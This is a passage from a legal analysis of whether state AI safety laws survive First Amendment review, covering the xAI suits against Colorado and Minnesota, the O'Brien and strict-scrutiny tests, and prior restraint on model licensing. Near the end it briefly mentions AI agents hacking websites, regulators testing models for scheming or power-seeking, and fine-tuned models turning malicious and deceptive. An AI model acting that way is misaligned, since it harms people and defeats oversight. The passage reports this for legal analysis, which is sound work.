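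Under Conway's distinction, a duty to test a model, guard its weights or keep a way to shut it down would concern how a developer builds and runs a system. *Garcia* supports such a duty much more firmly than a duty to stop the model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, which would concern the content of its answers. To defend a content rule like that, a state would have to rely on Conway's doubts about whether output is speech at all.

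A tort suit like Garcia's also burdens speech differently from a safety standard. It comes after someone has been hurt, and the plaintiff has to prove that the company's conduct caused the harm. The company may not know in advance which conversations will lead to liability, so it may become overcautious, like the bookseller in *Smith v. California*. A safety standard can be clearer because it can specify in advance what models must not do, but it restricts the answers available to everyone, including users who would never have harmed anybody.

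### A shooting and a false statement

One lawsuit comes closer to the misuse that safety laws are meant to prevent. A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company from her suit (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

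OpenAI could win that case without any ruling on speech if the judge finds that it owed the victims no legal duty. That win would help little against a safety law, because a legislature can create a new duty. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to use that suit as a model and lawmakers to learn from it which chatbot features they might prohibit.

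Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI had made. Defamation liability is one reason a developer might hesitate to claim a chatbot's answers as its own speech, since doing so may make it harder to deny responsibility for false ones. A company can defend its users' right to hear the answers without making that claim, as Character Technologies did.

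A plaintiff can sue a newspaper for defamation without denying that the article is speech. Similarly, a state could concede that weapon instructions are speech and still defend a ban on them.

### xAI's challenge to Colorado

A law Colorado passed in 2024 required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination". The term roughly means an AI system putting people at a disadvantage because of characteristics such as race or sex. The last version of SB 1047 also relied on a duty of reasonable care, but to prevent catastrophic harm.

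xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect (PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026)). Its complaint described developing an AI model as an "expressive act". It said the law would force the company to change its training data and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question, to fit the state's views (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*).

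xAI also accused the state of taking sides. The law made an exception for discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", words that xAI's complaint quotes, according to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. The company said Grok would have to give up its "disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's opinions, on racial justice in particular (Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). Its other free speech claims were that the law compelled speech and burdened the speech of Grok's users. It also argued that the law was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado and denied equal protection, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains.

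The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, supported the speech claim with *Hurley*, the Boston parade case. *Hurley* fits this dispute better than it fits most disputes about AI, because Massachusetts was also enforcing an anti-discrimination law.

But *Hurley* protected a parade, whereas Colorado's law was about decisions. Suppose a bank uses Grok to score loan applications. A law against discriminatory lending restricts what the bank does, and the bank can't escape it by saying that its refusals express an opinion about the applicants. If xAI could comply by changing only the system prompt for its lending product, Grok's public answers about race could stay the same. xAI's claim would be much stronger if compliance required retraining a single model behind both the lending product and the public chatbot, because then a rule about loans would also change Grok's answers to political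 questions. A court would need evidence about how the products work to decide which is true.

On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state's AI regulations (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). It alleged that Colorado was violating the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while excusing some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The department didn't adopt the free speech argument, and a judge who accepted the equal protection claim could strike down the law without considering whether training a model is expression.

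Colorado repealed the law on May 14, 2026, before any such ruling, and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026)). The new law focuses less on the technology and more on the real-world results of AI systems (PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026)). That should make it harder for xAI to argue that Colorado is dictating how it trains Grok. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the litigation was continuing in October, with enforcement suspended and the attorney general about to hold a hearing on rules under the new law.

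The federal government got much of what it wanted in Colorado, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors limited government, said the Justice Department's AI task force had "won its first legal challenge" there. But xAI did not get a precedent on speech, and a developer challenging another state's law can't cite the repeal as one.

If a court eventually accepted xAI's theory, only part of it would apply to a law against catastrophic misuse. A ban on helping people make biological weapons doesn't favor one side of a public debate, so the complaint about the state's ideology would be weak. The claim that developing a model is expressive could apply much more broadly. Almost any safety standard might require a developer to change its training or system prompts, and the developer could say that each change interfered with its expression.

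### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's law is closer in form to a misuse rule, because it bans a particular kind of AI output. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the law, HF 1606, covers tools that alter an image to add a realistic "intimate part" that wasn't in the original, and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and is *overbroad*, meaning it prohibits too much protected speech along with what the state may forbid.

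The company asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have briefly stopped the state from enforcing the ban. The judge refused on July 31 because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is unsympathetic to the company but still criticizes the law as not narrowly tailored. The Justice Department then filed in support of xAI (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

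xAI also wanted a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. A judge considering one normally asks four things: whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that harm compares with the harm to the other side, and what the public interest requires. On September 4 the judge ruled against xAI on the last three and didn't discuss the first. He found "without hesitation" that the balance favored the state, which has an interest in protecting people from the spread of sexualized images (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*).

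The ruling therefore leaves open whether AI-generated images are speech and whether Minnesota may ban the ones at issue. xAI appealed the same day, but the appeals court could uphold the decision because of the company's delay, without deciding either question. In March, another judge had already denied xAI an injunction against AB 2013, a California disclosure law. LawAI describes that case as a dispute over compelled speech.

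Even a full ruling on HF 1606 would be an imperfect guide to how courts would treat a ban on weapon instructions. A fake nude image can humiliate the person it depicts as soon as someone else sees it. Instructions for making a nerve agent cause harm only if someone follows them, so the state would have to show how much a model's answer adds to what that person could already do. On the other hand, the state would be trying to prevent mass killing. A picture is also a familiar form of expression, and some altered nudes may be lawful art or satire, but it is hard to imagine a working recipe for a nerve agent being either.

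## If a theory succeeds, what test must a safety law pass?

A judge who decides that model weights or outputs are speech must still decide whether a state may restrict them. Suppose a state forbids developers to release an AI model that would materially help someone make a mass-casualty weapon, unless it has effective safeguards. "Release" includes publishing the weights and offering the model as an online service. Officials can fine a developer that breaks the rule, but they don't approve models in advance. One developer's testers find that its new model gives working advice on making a nerve agent, and the developer sues for the right to release it anyway.

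The state will almost certainly win if the First Amendment doesn't apply, and will probably win under intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, either side could win. The state could avoid strict scrutiny by showing that the model's advice belongs to a category of speech that governments may punish, but that is harder to show than it may seem.

### If the First Amendment doesn't apply

A judge who rejects both theories will apply rational basis review. Preventing mass killing is a legitimate goal, and keeping dangerous models off the market is a reasonable way to pursue it. The state would not have to prove that safeguards work or that a milder rule would fail.

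Salib, who gives users weak rights as listeners, would ask only slightly more: the state's reason must be its real one.

A state that relied on this route alone would be taking a risk, as Colorado found after it banned conversion therapy for minors. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor, only talks with her clients. Colorado argued that it was regulating medical treatment, not speech, and two lower courts applied rational basis review. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the law regulated what Chiles could say, and sent the case back for much stricter review. If a state collected no evidence about AI because it expected judges to treat chatbots as unprotected, it would have little to defend its law with after a similar ruling.

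### *O'Brien*, step by step

In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. When the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, it set out a four-part version of intermediate scrutiny for laws that restrict expression only as a side effect of regulating something else. Salib and colleagues argue that a law like SB 1047 should face a test not much stricter than this one.

The government must have the power to pass the law, which is rarely a problem because states have general authority to protect public safety.

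The law must also further an important or substantial interest. The Court has accepted much smaller interests than preventing mass death, including preserving access to broadcast television and preventing petty crime. The state still has to show that its law would help, but judges don't demand certainty. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner gave up control. Congress feared that China would use the app to collect data on 170 million Americans. TikTok replied that this was unlikely because China had better ways of getting the information. The Court deferred to Congress's prediction, which it considered a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.

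Next, the government's interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression. The government wanted draft cards intact so that the draft would run smoothly, and it would have objected even if O'Brien had burned his card to keep warm. A state can make a similar argument about published weights, because it fears what people will do by running the model, not what the numbers might express. The argument is harder to make about a chatbot's answer, because the danger comes from what the user learns by reading it. Salib replies that the state objects to mass death, not to the advocacy of bioterrorism.

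Finally, the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The test is worded more strictly, allowing no more restriction than is "essential," but the Court has repeatedly said that the state need not choose the least restrictive option.

For an online service, the main burden is that safeguards also block some harmless questions. A nursing student who asks how nerve agents affect the lungs might be refused. A modest number of such mistakes should be acceptable under intermediate scrutiny, but a rule that made chatbots refuse most chemistry questions would not be. Salib says regulators should target material assistance with especially dangerous compounds rather than chemistry in general.

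The exception for safeguards helps much less with open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards. In practice, the law comes close to banning publication of this model's weights. It could still pass the test, because the developer is allowed to publish its research, release safer models and offer this one online with safeguards.

### Is the law about a capability or a message?

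The developer will argue that the state has to read a model's answers to know whether the law applies, so the law is content-based and must pass strict scrutiny rather than the *O'Brien* test. The state will answer that it is regulating what the model enables, regardless of what the model's words express.

*Corley* supports the state's answer for software, since the court applied intermediate scrutiny to a limit on a program that unscrambled DVDs. But a chatbot's recipe does nothing until a person reads and follows it, which makes *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) a closer precedent.

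In *Holder*, a group of Americans wanted to advise organizations the government had designated as terrorist, for example on how to settle disputes peacefully under international law. A federal statute made it a crime to give such organizations "material support", including training and expert advice. The government argued that it was regulating conduct. The Court disagreed, because whether the Americans could speak depended on what they said. The statute allowed them to share general knowledge but not to teach a specific skill. The example law draws nearly the same line, since it lets a chatbot explain what a nerve agent is but not how to make one.

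*TikTok* strengthens the developer's argument. The Court cited *Holder* as an example of a law that regulates speech by its "function or purpose", and contrasted such laws with content-neutral ones. So the state gains little by saying that it is concerned with the function of the model's answers. In a 2022 case about billboards, the Court said that a distinction based on function is not always content-based, but is when it stands in for one based on subject matter. "Material help in making a weapon" looks like a description of subject matter as well as function.

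The Court also noted that TikTok could not escape the federal law by changing what appeared on the app, because the problem was who controlled the app. A developer, however, can escape the example law by training its model to answer differently, which is the purpose of requiring safeguards. This suggests that the law is based on content.

Under *Chiles*, a state has two ways to argue that a law restricts speech only incidentally to regulating conduct. It can show that the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, or that the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content. The Court's example of the second was a ban on outdoor fires that also stops people from burning flags, which is close to the example that Salib and colleagues use. The comparison with fires fits published weights much better than outputs, because a fire marshal can enforce the ban without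 knowing what the protesters mean, while an official enforcing the example law has to read the chatbot's answers.

The industry group NetChoice says *Chiles* ended the "labeling game", in which governments call speech conduct to avoid strict review. That is fair as a warning to states, but *Chiles* was an unusually easy case because Colorado's law favored one viewpoint. It let counselors support a client's gender transition but forbade them to help the same client reverse it. The example law applies regardless of viewpoint, even to a model that condemns chemical warfare while explaining how to wage it.

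Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately in *Chiles* that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question. She noted that the Court has often relaxed its standard when there is no real danger that officials are suppressing ideas. A rule against nerve agent recipes seems a good candidate for a relaxed standard, though only two justices signed the opinion.

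#### Two attempts to keep intermediate scrutiny

Salib argues that intermediate scrutiny can still apply even though officials must read the answers. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a zoning law that confined adult theaters to part of a city. Officials had to know what the theaters showed, but the Court treated the law as content-neutral because its purpose was to prevent crime nearby. In Salib's view, an AI model, like a theater, is a place or tool for expression, and the purpose of a weapons rule is also to prevent crime.

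The argument from *Renton* has two weaknesses. First, the Court explained in *TikTok* that either a law's wording or its justification can make it content-based, so an innocent justification doesn't save a law whose wording singles out particular content. Second, the crime in *Renton* didn't depend on theatergoers learning how to commit it from the films, but when someone makes a weapon by following a chatbot's recipe, the harm comes directly from the recipe's content. *Renton* is therefore most useful to a state that has already persuaded the judge that a model is only a tool for speech.

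A more recent precedent may help the state more. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes certain sexually explicit websites check visitors' ages. Adults have a right to see this material, and the law plainly depends on what the websites show. But minors have no such right, and the Court applied intermediate scrutiny because it decided that checking everyone's age burdened adults only incidentally. Justice Kagan, writing for three dissenters, thought the law required strict scrutiny because it burdened protected speech based on its content (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*).

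A state could borrow the majority's reasoning and argue that if it may forbid working instructions for a nerve agent, it may also require safeguards that keep those instructions from users, even if the safeguards sometimes hinder a nursing student. The comparison works only if the instructions are unprotected. Texas could rely on a long-established rule that states may keep some sexual material from minors. No court has recognized a similar rule for weapon instructions, so a state defending an AI safety law would first have to fit them into an existing category of unprotected speech.

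*Paxton* also makes it hard to predict how the justices would vote. Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny to a viewpoint-neutral law. Less than a year later, in her own *Chiles* opinion, she explained why such laws sometimes deserve an easier test. The six justices in the *Paxton* majority were more lenient toward Texas, but all of them joined the Court's opinion in *Chiles*.

#### Could the test differ for weights?

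The state has a better claim to intermediate scrutiny for open weights, since nobody learns the recipe by reading the file. But a developer that wins on outputs could rely on that ruling here too. If a state banned a printing plate because of the pamphlet it would print, few judges would call the ban content-neutral just because people don't read the plate. The state could answer that a plate prints one pamphlet, while a model can also carry out tasks, such as running laboratory software, without telling anyone anything. Its case would be stronger if it measured the danger by what people manage to do with the model rather than by how its answers read.

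Paradis reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He wants strict scrutiny for laws aimed at language models themselves, but says courts have long reviewed restrictions on instructions under *O'Brien*. On his view, the open-weight part of the example law is more vulnerable to challenge. After *Chiles*, however, a state would be unwise to rely on *O'Brien* to defend restrictions on instructions in plain English.

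### Can the law survive strict scrutiny?

If the court applies strict scrutiny, the state should have no trouble showing that stopping chemical and biological attacks is a compelling interest. The dispute would be about whether a less restrictive rule would work as well.

Salib thinks a rule against only the most dangerous outputs, such as instructions for the nerve agent VX, might survive, but he doubts it would keep people safe. A model that withholds those instructions during testing may still produce them once millions of users try to get around its safeguards, so he wants regulators to act on warning signs as well. For instance, if a model helps testers make tear gas or rat poison, its safeguards may be weak. Salib calls this added restriction a "buffer zone", and he fears that a court applying strict scrutiny would strike it down for restricting too much.

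His main authority is *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the 2004 decision against a federal law meant to keep online pornography from children. The Court thought that filters on home computers might protect children with less harm to adults' speech. In *Paxton* (2025), the Court gave Texas an easier test than it had used in 2004, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains. That could help a state that wants a buffer zone, but only if the state can persuade the judge to apply the easier test.

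The state could also write a more precise rule that still treats answers about rat poison as a warning sign. Regulators could ask a model about rat poison and order the developer to investigate if it answers, but could fine the developer only for releasing a model that helps with mass-casualty weapons. This would be consistent with Salib's point about testing and would restrict much less speech than a ban on discussing rat poison.

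A law can survive strict scrutiny. The government won in *Holder* because the Court accepted that even advice on peaceful methods could free up a terrorist group's resources and give it legitimacy. The D.C. Circuit (2024) also upheld the TikTok law after assuming that strict scrutiny applied. It found the national security reasons compelling and rejected TikTok's proposed security agreement as an alternative. The Supreme Court later upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, so it did not rule on the D.C. Circuit's strict scrutiny analysis.

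*Holder* helps the state show that its interest is important, but it helps much less in justifying a broad restriction. The statute banned advice that people gave to particular terrorist groups or in coordination with them, and left everyone free to speak independently, even in the groups' favor. A developer that releases a model to the public isn't coordinating with anybody. Most of the model's users have no interest in weapons, and the few who ask about them may be students or novelists.

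Barthold expects most proposed rules about AI outputs to fail strict scrutiny. One of his examples is a New York bill to stop chatbots from giving substantive advice that would amount to practicing medicine, law or several other professions without a license. He calls the bill "woefully overbroad" because it would also discourage chatbots from explaining a statute or surveying treatment options. The example law is far narrower and prevents a far worse harm. But a challenger could make the same objection if the line between explaining a nerve agent's chemistry and giving "material help" were unclear.

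### Are weapon instructions speech that a state may punish?

Governments may punish a few kinds of speech, such as fraud, defamation and threats, without meeting strict scrutiny. Salib and colleagues say that SB 1047's hazardous capabilities would "almost certainly" fall into one of these categories. They give two examples, speech integral to criminal conduct and speech that materially assists foreign terrorists.

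The terrorism example is doubtful. As the Court said in *Chiles*, *Holder* called for strict scrutiny, which the government satisfied, so the case did not put material support outside the First Amendment. *Chiles* also makes it hard for a state to create a new category of unprotected speech. The state must show a long tradition of restricting that particular kind of speech, which "dangerous AI output" lacks, and it can't combine several narrow traditions into a broader one.

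#### *Brandenburg* and incitement

Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish speech for encouraging crime only if the speaker means to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Salib thinks safety laws would have great difficulty passing this test. Developers usually don't want their models to help criminals, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a model itself to intend harm. The state also wants to act long before any attack is imminent.

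*Brandenburg* is the wrong test here because it is about urging people to commit crimes, which makes these problems less serious. A chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent without urging anyone to use it, or even while asking the user not to. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) shows how a court might treat instructions.

#### *Rice v. Paladin* and aiding a crime

Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual on contract killing. A man bought it, followed many of its instructions and murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding the murders. The Fourth Circuit allowed the suit to proceed because it read *Brandenburg* as protecting abstract advocacy of crime but not detailed instructions for committing it.

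The state would like to describe its law in the same way, but Paladin had agreed, for that stage of the case, that it intended to help criminals and knew they would use the book. The court relied heavily on this concession and suggested that a publisher would not normally be liable merely because it could foresee misuse of its work. A developer that spent months teaching its model to refuse weapons questions is in a very different position from Paladin.

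The developer in the example is somewhere between the two. Its testers have told it that the model gives working advice, so it would be releasing the model knowing the danger. But knowing that some unidentified user may do harm is not the same as intending to help that user. *Rice* was also a suit over three murders, whereas the example law applies before anyone has committed a crime.

The category for speech integral to crime has a similar limit. *Chiles* requires "a close causal connection" between the speech and some separate unlawful conduct. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), for example, the Supreme Court let a state stop union pickets who were pressing an ice company to make an illegal agreement. *Chiles* gives the promotion of contraband for sale as another example.

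A nerve agent recipe fits this description more easily than Chiles's counseling did, because making a nerve agent for an attack is a serious crime, while her clients could lawfully do everything she discussed with them. If a user tells a chatbot that he plans to poison a train station and it helps him, its answer is closely connected to his crime. The connection is much weaker if a toxicologist gets the same answer, and weaker still if the developer has only posted a file that either of them could download.

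Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the teaching to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that this particular student intends to use it that way. A challenger would offer this statute as a less restrictive alternative to the example law. The state's best reply is that the statute depends on what a teacher knows about a student. A developer may have millions of users and know little about most of them, and it will know even less about people who run its model on their own computers.

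The category may therefore support a narrow duty to stop helping users who have revealed a criminal plan, but it doesn't easily support a ban on releasing the whole model. The state should therefore be ready to satisfy one of the ordinary tests.

### What would the state have to prove?

A state needs different evidence for a hosted model, which the developer runs on its own servers, than for one whose weights it publishes.

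| What the judge would want to know | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is it? | What users can get from the model despite its safeguards | What users can get after removing the safeguards |
| How much does it add? | Help beyond textbooks, search engines and rival chatbots | Help beyond those sources and the models that people can already download |
| What narrower rules are available? | Filters for a few weapons topics, identity checks for sensitive requests, suspension of suspicious accounts | Removing dangerous material from the training data, sharing weights only with vetted laboratories, publishing a less capable version |
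| What lawful activity would suffer? | Harmless questions that the safeguards block | Research and private use that an online service can't replace |

The best evidence of danger would be an experiment. Researchers could give two similar groups a harmless task that requires many of the same skills as making a weapon, with one group using the model and the other using only the ordinary internet. If the group with the model did much better, the state could show how much the model adds. The evidence that Salib cited in 2024 is more indirect. It includes drug-discovery software that proposed chemicals deadlier than VX, but a terrorist would still have to make, store and spread such a chemical.

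Under intermediate scrutiny, the state could combine evidence like this with reasonable predictions. Strict scrutiny leaves much less room for uncertainty. When California tried to restrict the sale of violent video games to minors, it offered studies linking the games to aggression, but the Supreme Court found them inadequate because they did not prove that the games caused the aggression. A state can't run a full test of whether a chatbot causes chemical attacks, so it would have to persuade the judge that a realistic substitute for that test is good enough.

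Congress might be able to defend a safety law more easily than a state could. In *TikTok*, the Court substantially deferred to the government's judgment about national security and foreign affairs, where evidence is often hard to obtain. A state could ask for similar deference when it predicts threats to public safety, but it has no foreign policy and usually has less access to intelligence. The Court also stressed that its decision was narrow and that a law aimed at anyone other than TikTok would need its own analysis.

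For a hosted model, the state's strongest argument is that the law requires something developers can do. The state could support this by showing that existing filters stop most weapons requests and rarely interfere with other questions. The developer might reply that it already uses such filters voluntarily, so the law is unnecessary. The state could answer with evidence that some companies don't use filters, or stop using them under competitive pressure.

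If people can already download an equally capable model, banning the release of another model's weights would make little difference, and the state would struggle to show that its law advances public safety at all. The Court said in *TikTok* that a government need not solve every part of a problem at once, so the state doesn't have to control foreign models before it regulates domestic ones. But it does need to show that the release would make an attack easier. The state's advantage is that a developer can't recall published weights, so a mistake could be permanent, while a mistake with a hosted model may last only until the company fixes a filter.

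A challenger could also argue that the state should regulate other steps in making a weapon, for example by requiring companies that sell chemicals or custom-made DNA to check their customers. Such checks restrict no speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state can adopt them and still regulate AI models. Under strict scrutiny, it would have to explain why the checks are not enough, perhaps by showing that an attacker could get the materials from sellers who don't check.

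### Two rules that would probably fail

Suppose the state instead forbade models to criticize the government. The rule would fail under *O'Brien* because the state's only interest in it is suppressing expression. It would also fail strict scrutiny because avoiding criticism isn't a compelling interest, and better evidence couldn't make it one. The state couldn't save the rule by limiting it to a category of speech that it may punish. As Kagan noted in *Chiles*, the Court has refused to allow viewpoint discrimination even within categories such as fighting words and obscenity. So even if a state may ban nerve agent recipes, it can't ban only those that criticize the governor.

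The rule is hardest to attack if outputs have no protection at all, which is one reason Salib keeps some rights for listeners. He acknowledges that those rights may not always be enough, since in *Mandel*, the visa case, the Court upheld a law against one political viewpoint. Salib suspects that this part of *Mandel* depended on the immigration and national security context.

Suppose the state forbade the release of any model unless its developer could prove that no user would ever get a harmful answer from it. This rule doesn't favor a viewpoint, and its stated purpose is legitimate. But no developer could meet it, because even a model that knows little chemistry might give somebody bad advice about mixing cleaning products. The rule would ban many harmless models to stop a few dangerous ones, so it would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. The Court noted in *TikTok* its special concern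 about laws that "foreclose an entire medium of expression". Salib and colleagues agree that a state could not set its standard impossibly high on purpose, or reject every developer's safety certification without reading it.

They don't think a standard is unconstitutional just because current models fail it. In their example, safety experts manage to get a model to design a new bioweapon because nobody knows how to make its safeguards reliable. The developer may then have to keep the model off the market until the technology improves, which the professors don't see as a First Amendment violation.

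Their conclusion is sound if the standard applies only to dangerous models. Under the example law, a model that gives no material help with weapons needs no special safeguards, so the public would still have plenty of models to use. The conclusion would be much less convincing if nearly every useful model could give such help. The standard would then take away a tool that people use to write, study and argue about politics, and the state would need strong evidence that no workable set of safeguards would allow people to keep using it.

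## Is a rule that models need approval before release a prior restraint?

Suppose a state requires every developer of a powerful model to get an agency's approval before releasing it, instead of fining developers that release dangerous models. If the First Amendment covers neither weights nor outputs, this rule is no more suspect than requiring a company to get approval to sell a new drug. If it covers either, the rule may be a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than almost any other limit on speech.

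Chamber of Progress used the term loosely when it called SB 1047 a prior restraint. Under the version that passed, a developer didn't need an official's permission to release a model, though it risked penalties afterward for releasing an unsafe one. The federal government came much closer to a prior restraint in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a license before foreign nationals could use two of Anthropic's models.

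### Why courts distrust prior restraints

England licensed printing until 1695, and many eighteenth-century lawyers thought that freedom of the press meant little more than freedom from such licensing. Judges today also have practical reasons to distrust licensing. If a state prosecutes a publisher after publication, it has to prove its case at trial, and the public has already seen the work. When a censor refuses permission, hardly anyone can tell whether the refusal was sensible. Censors also risk more blame for approving something harmful than for refusing something harmless.

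In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down "malicious" newspapers as nuisances. The Court allowed for a few extreme exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

Forty years later, the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the government asked the courts to stop it. In an unsigned opinion of only a few sentences, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met its heavy burden. Mark and Scher describe that burden as proving that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". They attribute the phrase to the Court as a whole, but it comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which one other justice joined. The exact standard is therefore less settled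 than they suggest, though any version of it is hard to meet.

A trial judge in Wisconsin thought the government had justified a prior restraint in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The Atomic Energy Act treats much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes an industrial effort that few countries can manage. But he thought the article might help a country build one sooner, and that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, so he ordered the magazine not to publish it.

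The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper called the *Press Connection* printed a letter that revealed much the same information. No appeals court ruled on Warren's order, and other judges don't have to follow it.

*Progressive* is still the best precedent for a government that wants to stop a dangerous AI model before its release. Warren did not require proof that the article alone would enable anyone to build a bomb, and a government might similarly argue that a model would save weapon makers crucial time. But Warren was reviewing a single article, and the government could point to the passages it feared. An agency reviewing a model would have to predict how it will answer questions that nobody has asked yet. The agency would also block everything else the model could produce, whereas Warren's order covered only the restricted technical information.

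Courts prefer punishment after publication because they assume that society can survive the occasional abuse. But if someone uses a model to carry out a nerve agent attack, a fine won't help the victims. This is a good argument for requiring approval before release, and it didn't apply to most older forms of speech. It is strongest for published weights, which a developer can't recall.

### What *Freedman* requires of a licensing scheme

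Governments may sometimes require permission for speech if they follow strict procedures. Ronald Freedman, who ran a movie theater in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state conceded that the censors would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction anyway, because the process gave filmmakers too little protection against a wrong decision. Under the Court's rules:

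- the censor must decide within a short, fixed period, and must then either grant the license or go to court to stop the film;
- the court must rule promptly;
- the censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film, and the exhibitor need not prove that it does.

Other cases also require licensing laws to give officials clear standards. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* relied on these principles when it struck down the encryption rules.

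The Supreme Court has read "short" strictly. In 1968 it rejected a Chicago film licensing ordinance partly because the city could take 50 to 57 days before a dispute reached court. A serious safety review of a new AI model might easily take that long.

Two later cases are more favorable to licensing. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licenses for adult businesses, the lead opinion required a prompt decision and access to court but did not require the city to start the court case itself. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that permits for large events in parks didn't need *Freedman*'s procedures at all, because the city was managing the use of its parks without regard to what anyone said there. Mark and Scher infer that a content-neutral scheme needs no procedural safeguards. That goes slightly too far, since the Court in *Thomas* still required adequate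 standards and effective judicial review.

### Licensing models and classifying research

Mark and Scher consider two policies for dangerous AI. Under *approval regulation*, a developer would need an agency's approval before training a model, publishing its weights or offering it through an API. Under *research classification*, the government could declare certain findings about AI secret, as it does with nuclear research, and punish anyone who published them.

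They expect courts to treat classification much more harshly, because an order against publishing a scientific paper would face roughly the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. Classification alone might not restrain anyone outside government. In 1971, the New York Times published material that was already classified, and the restraint began only when the government went to court. Still, classification would be pointless if nobody enforced it.

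In 2025 Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructiveness as the government had demonstrated the bomb's. By November 2026, however, AI agents had hacked companies and government websites, according to Swenson's Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Those incidents would help a government show that AI systems can cause harm, but they would help much less in showing that a particular paper would cause immediate and irreparable damage. A paper with step-by-step instructions for making a widely available model design a pathogen would be a far better candidate for secrecy than one about training models more efficiently.

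Mark and Scher are more optimistic about approval regulation, which they class as an "administrative" prior restraint. They argue that an agency would test models for dangerous conduct, such as scheming or seeking power, rather than judge ideas. They contrast this with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which changes the subject when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests. But they concede that an agency worried about bioweapons would probably have to consider the content of a model's text. A court might then call the scheme content-based, and the agency could not rely on the lenient rule for park permits.

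They also raise an objection to their own proposal, which is that training can have unintended side effects. In one experiment, language models trained to write insecure code sometimes became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. A developer that retrained a model to pass a government safety test might similarly change how it discusses politics. An agency could reduce this problem by setting the result a model must achieve and letting the developer decide how.

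A bigger difficulty is that the agencies Mark and Scher use as templates don't work the way *Freedman* requires. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe and effective. Mark and Scher likewise want AI companies to demonstrate safety before release, but their list of safeguards puts the burden on the government to justify a refusal. These requirements conflict unless the developer only has to supply test results and the agency then has to prove that those results show an unacceptable danger.

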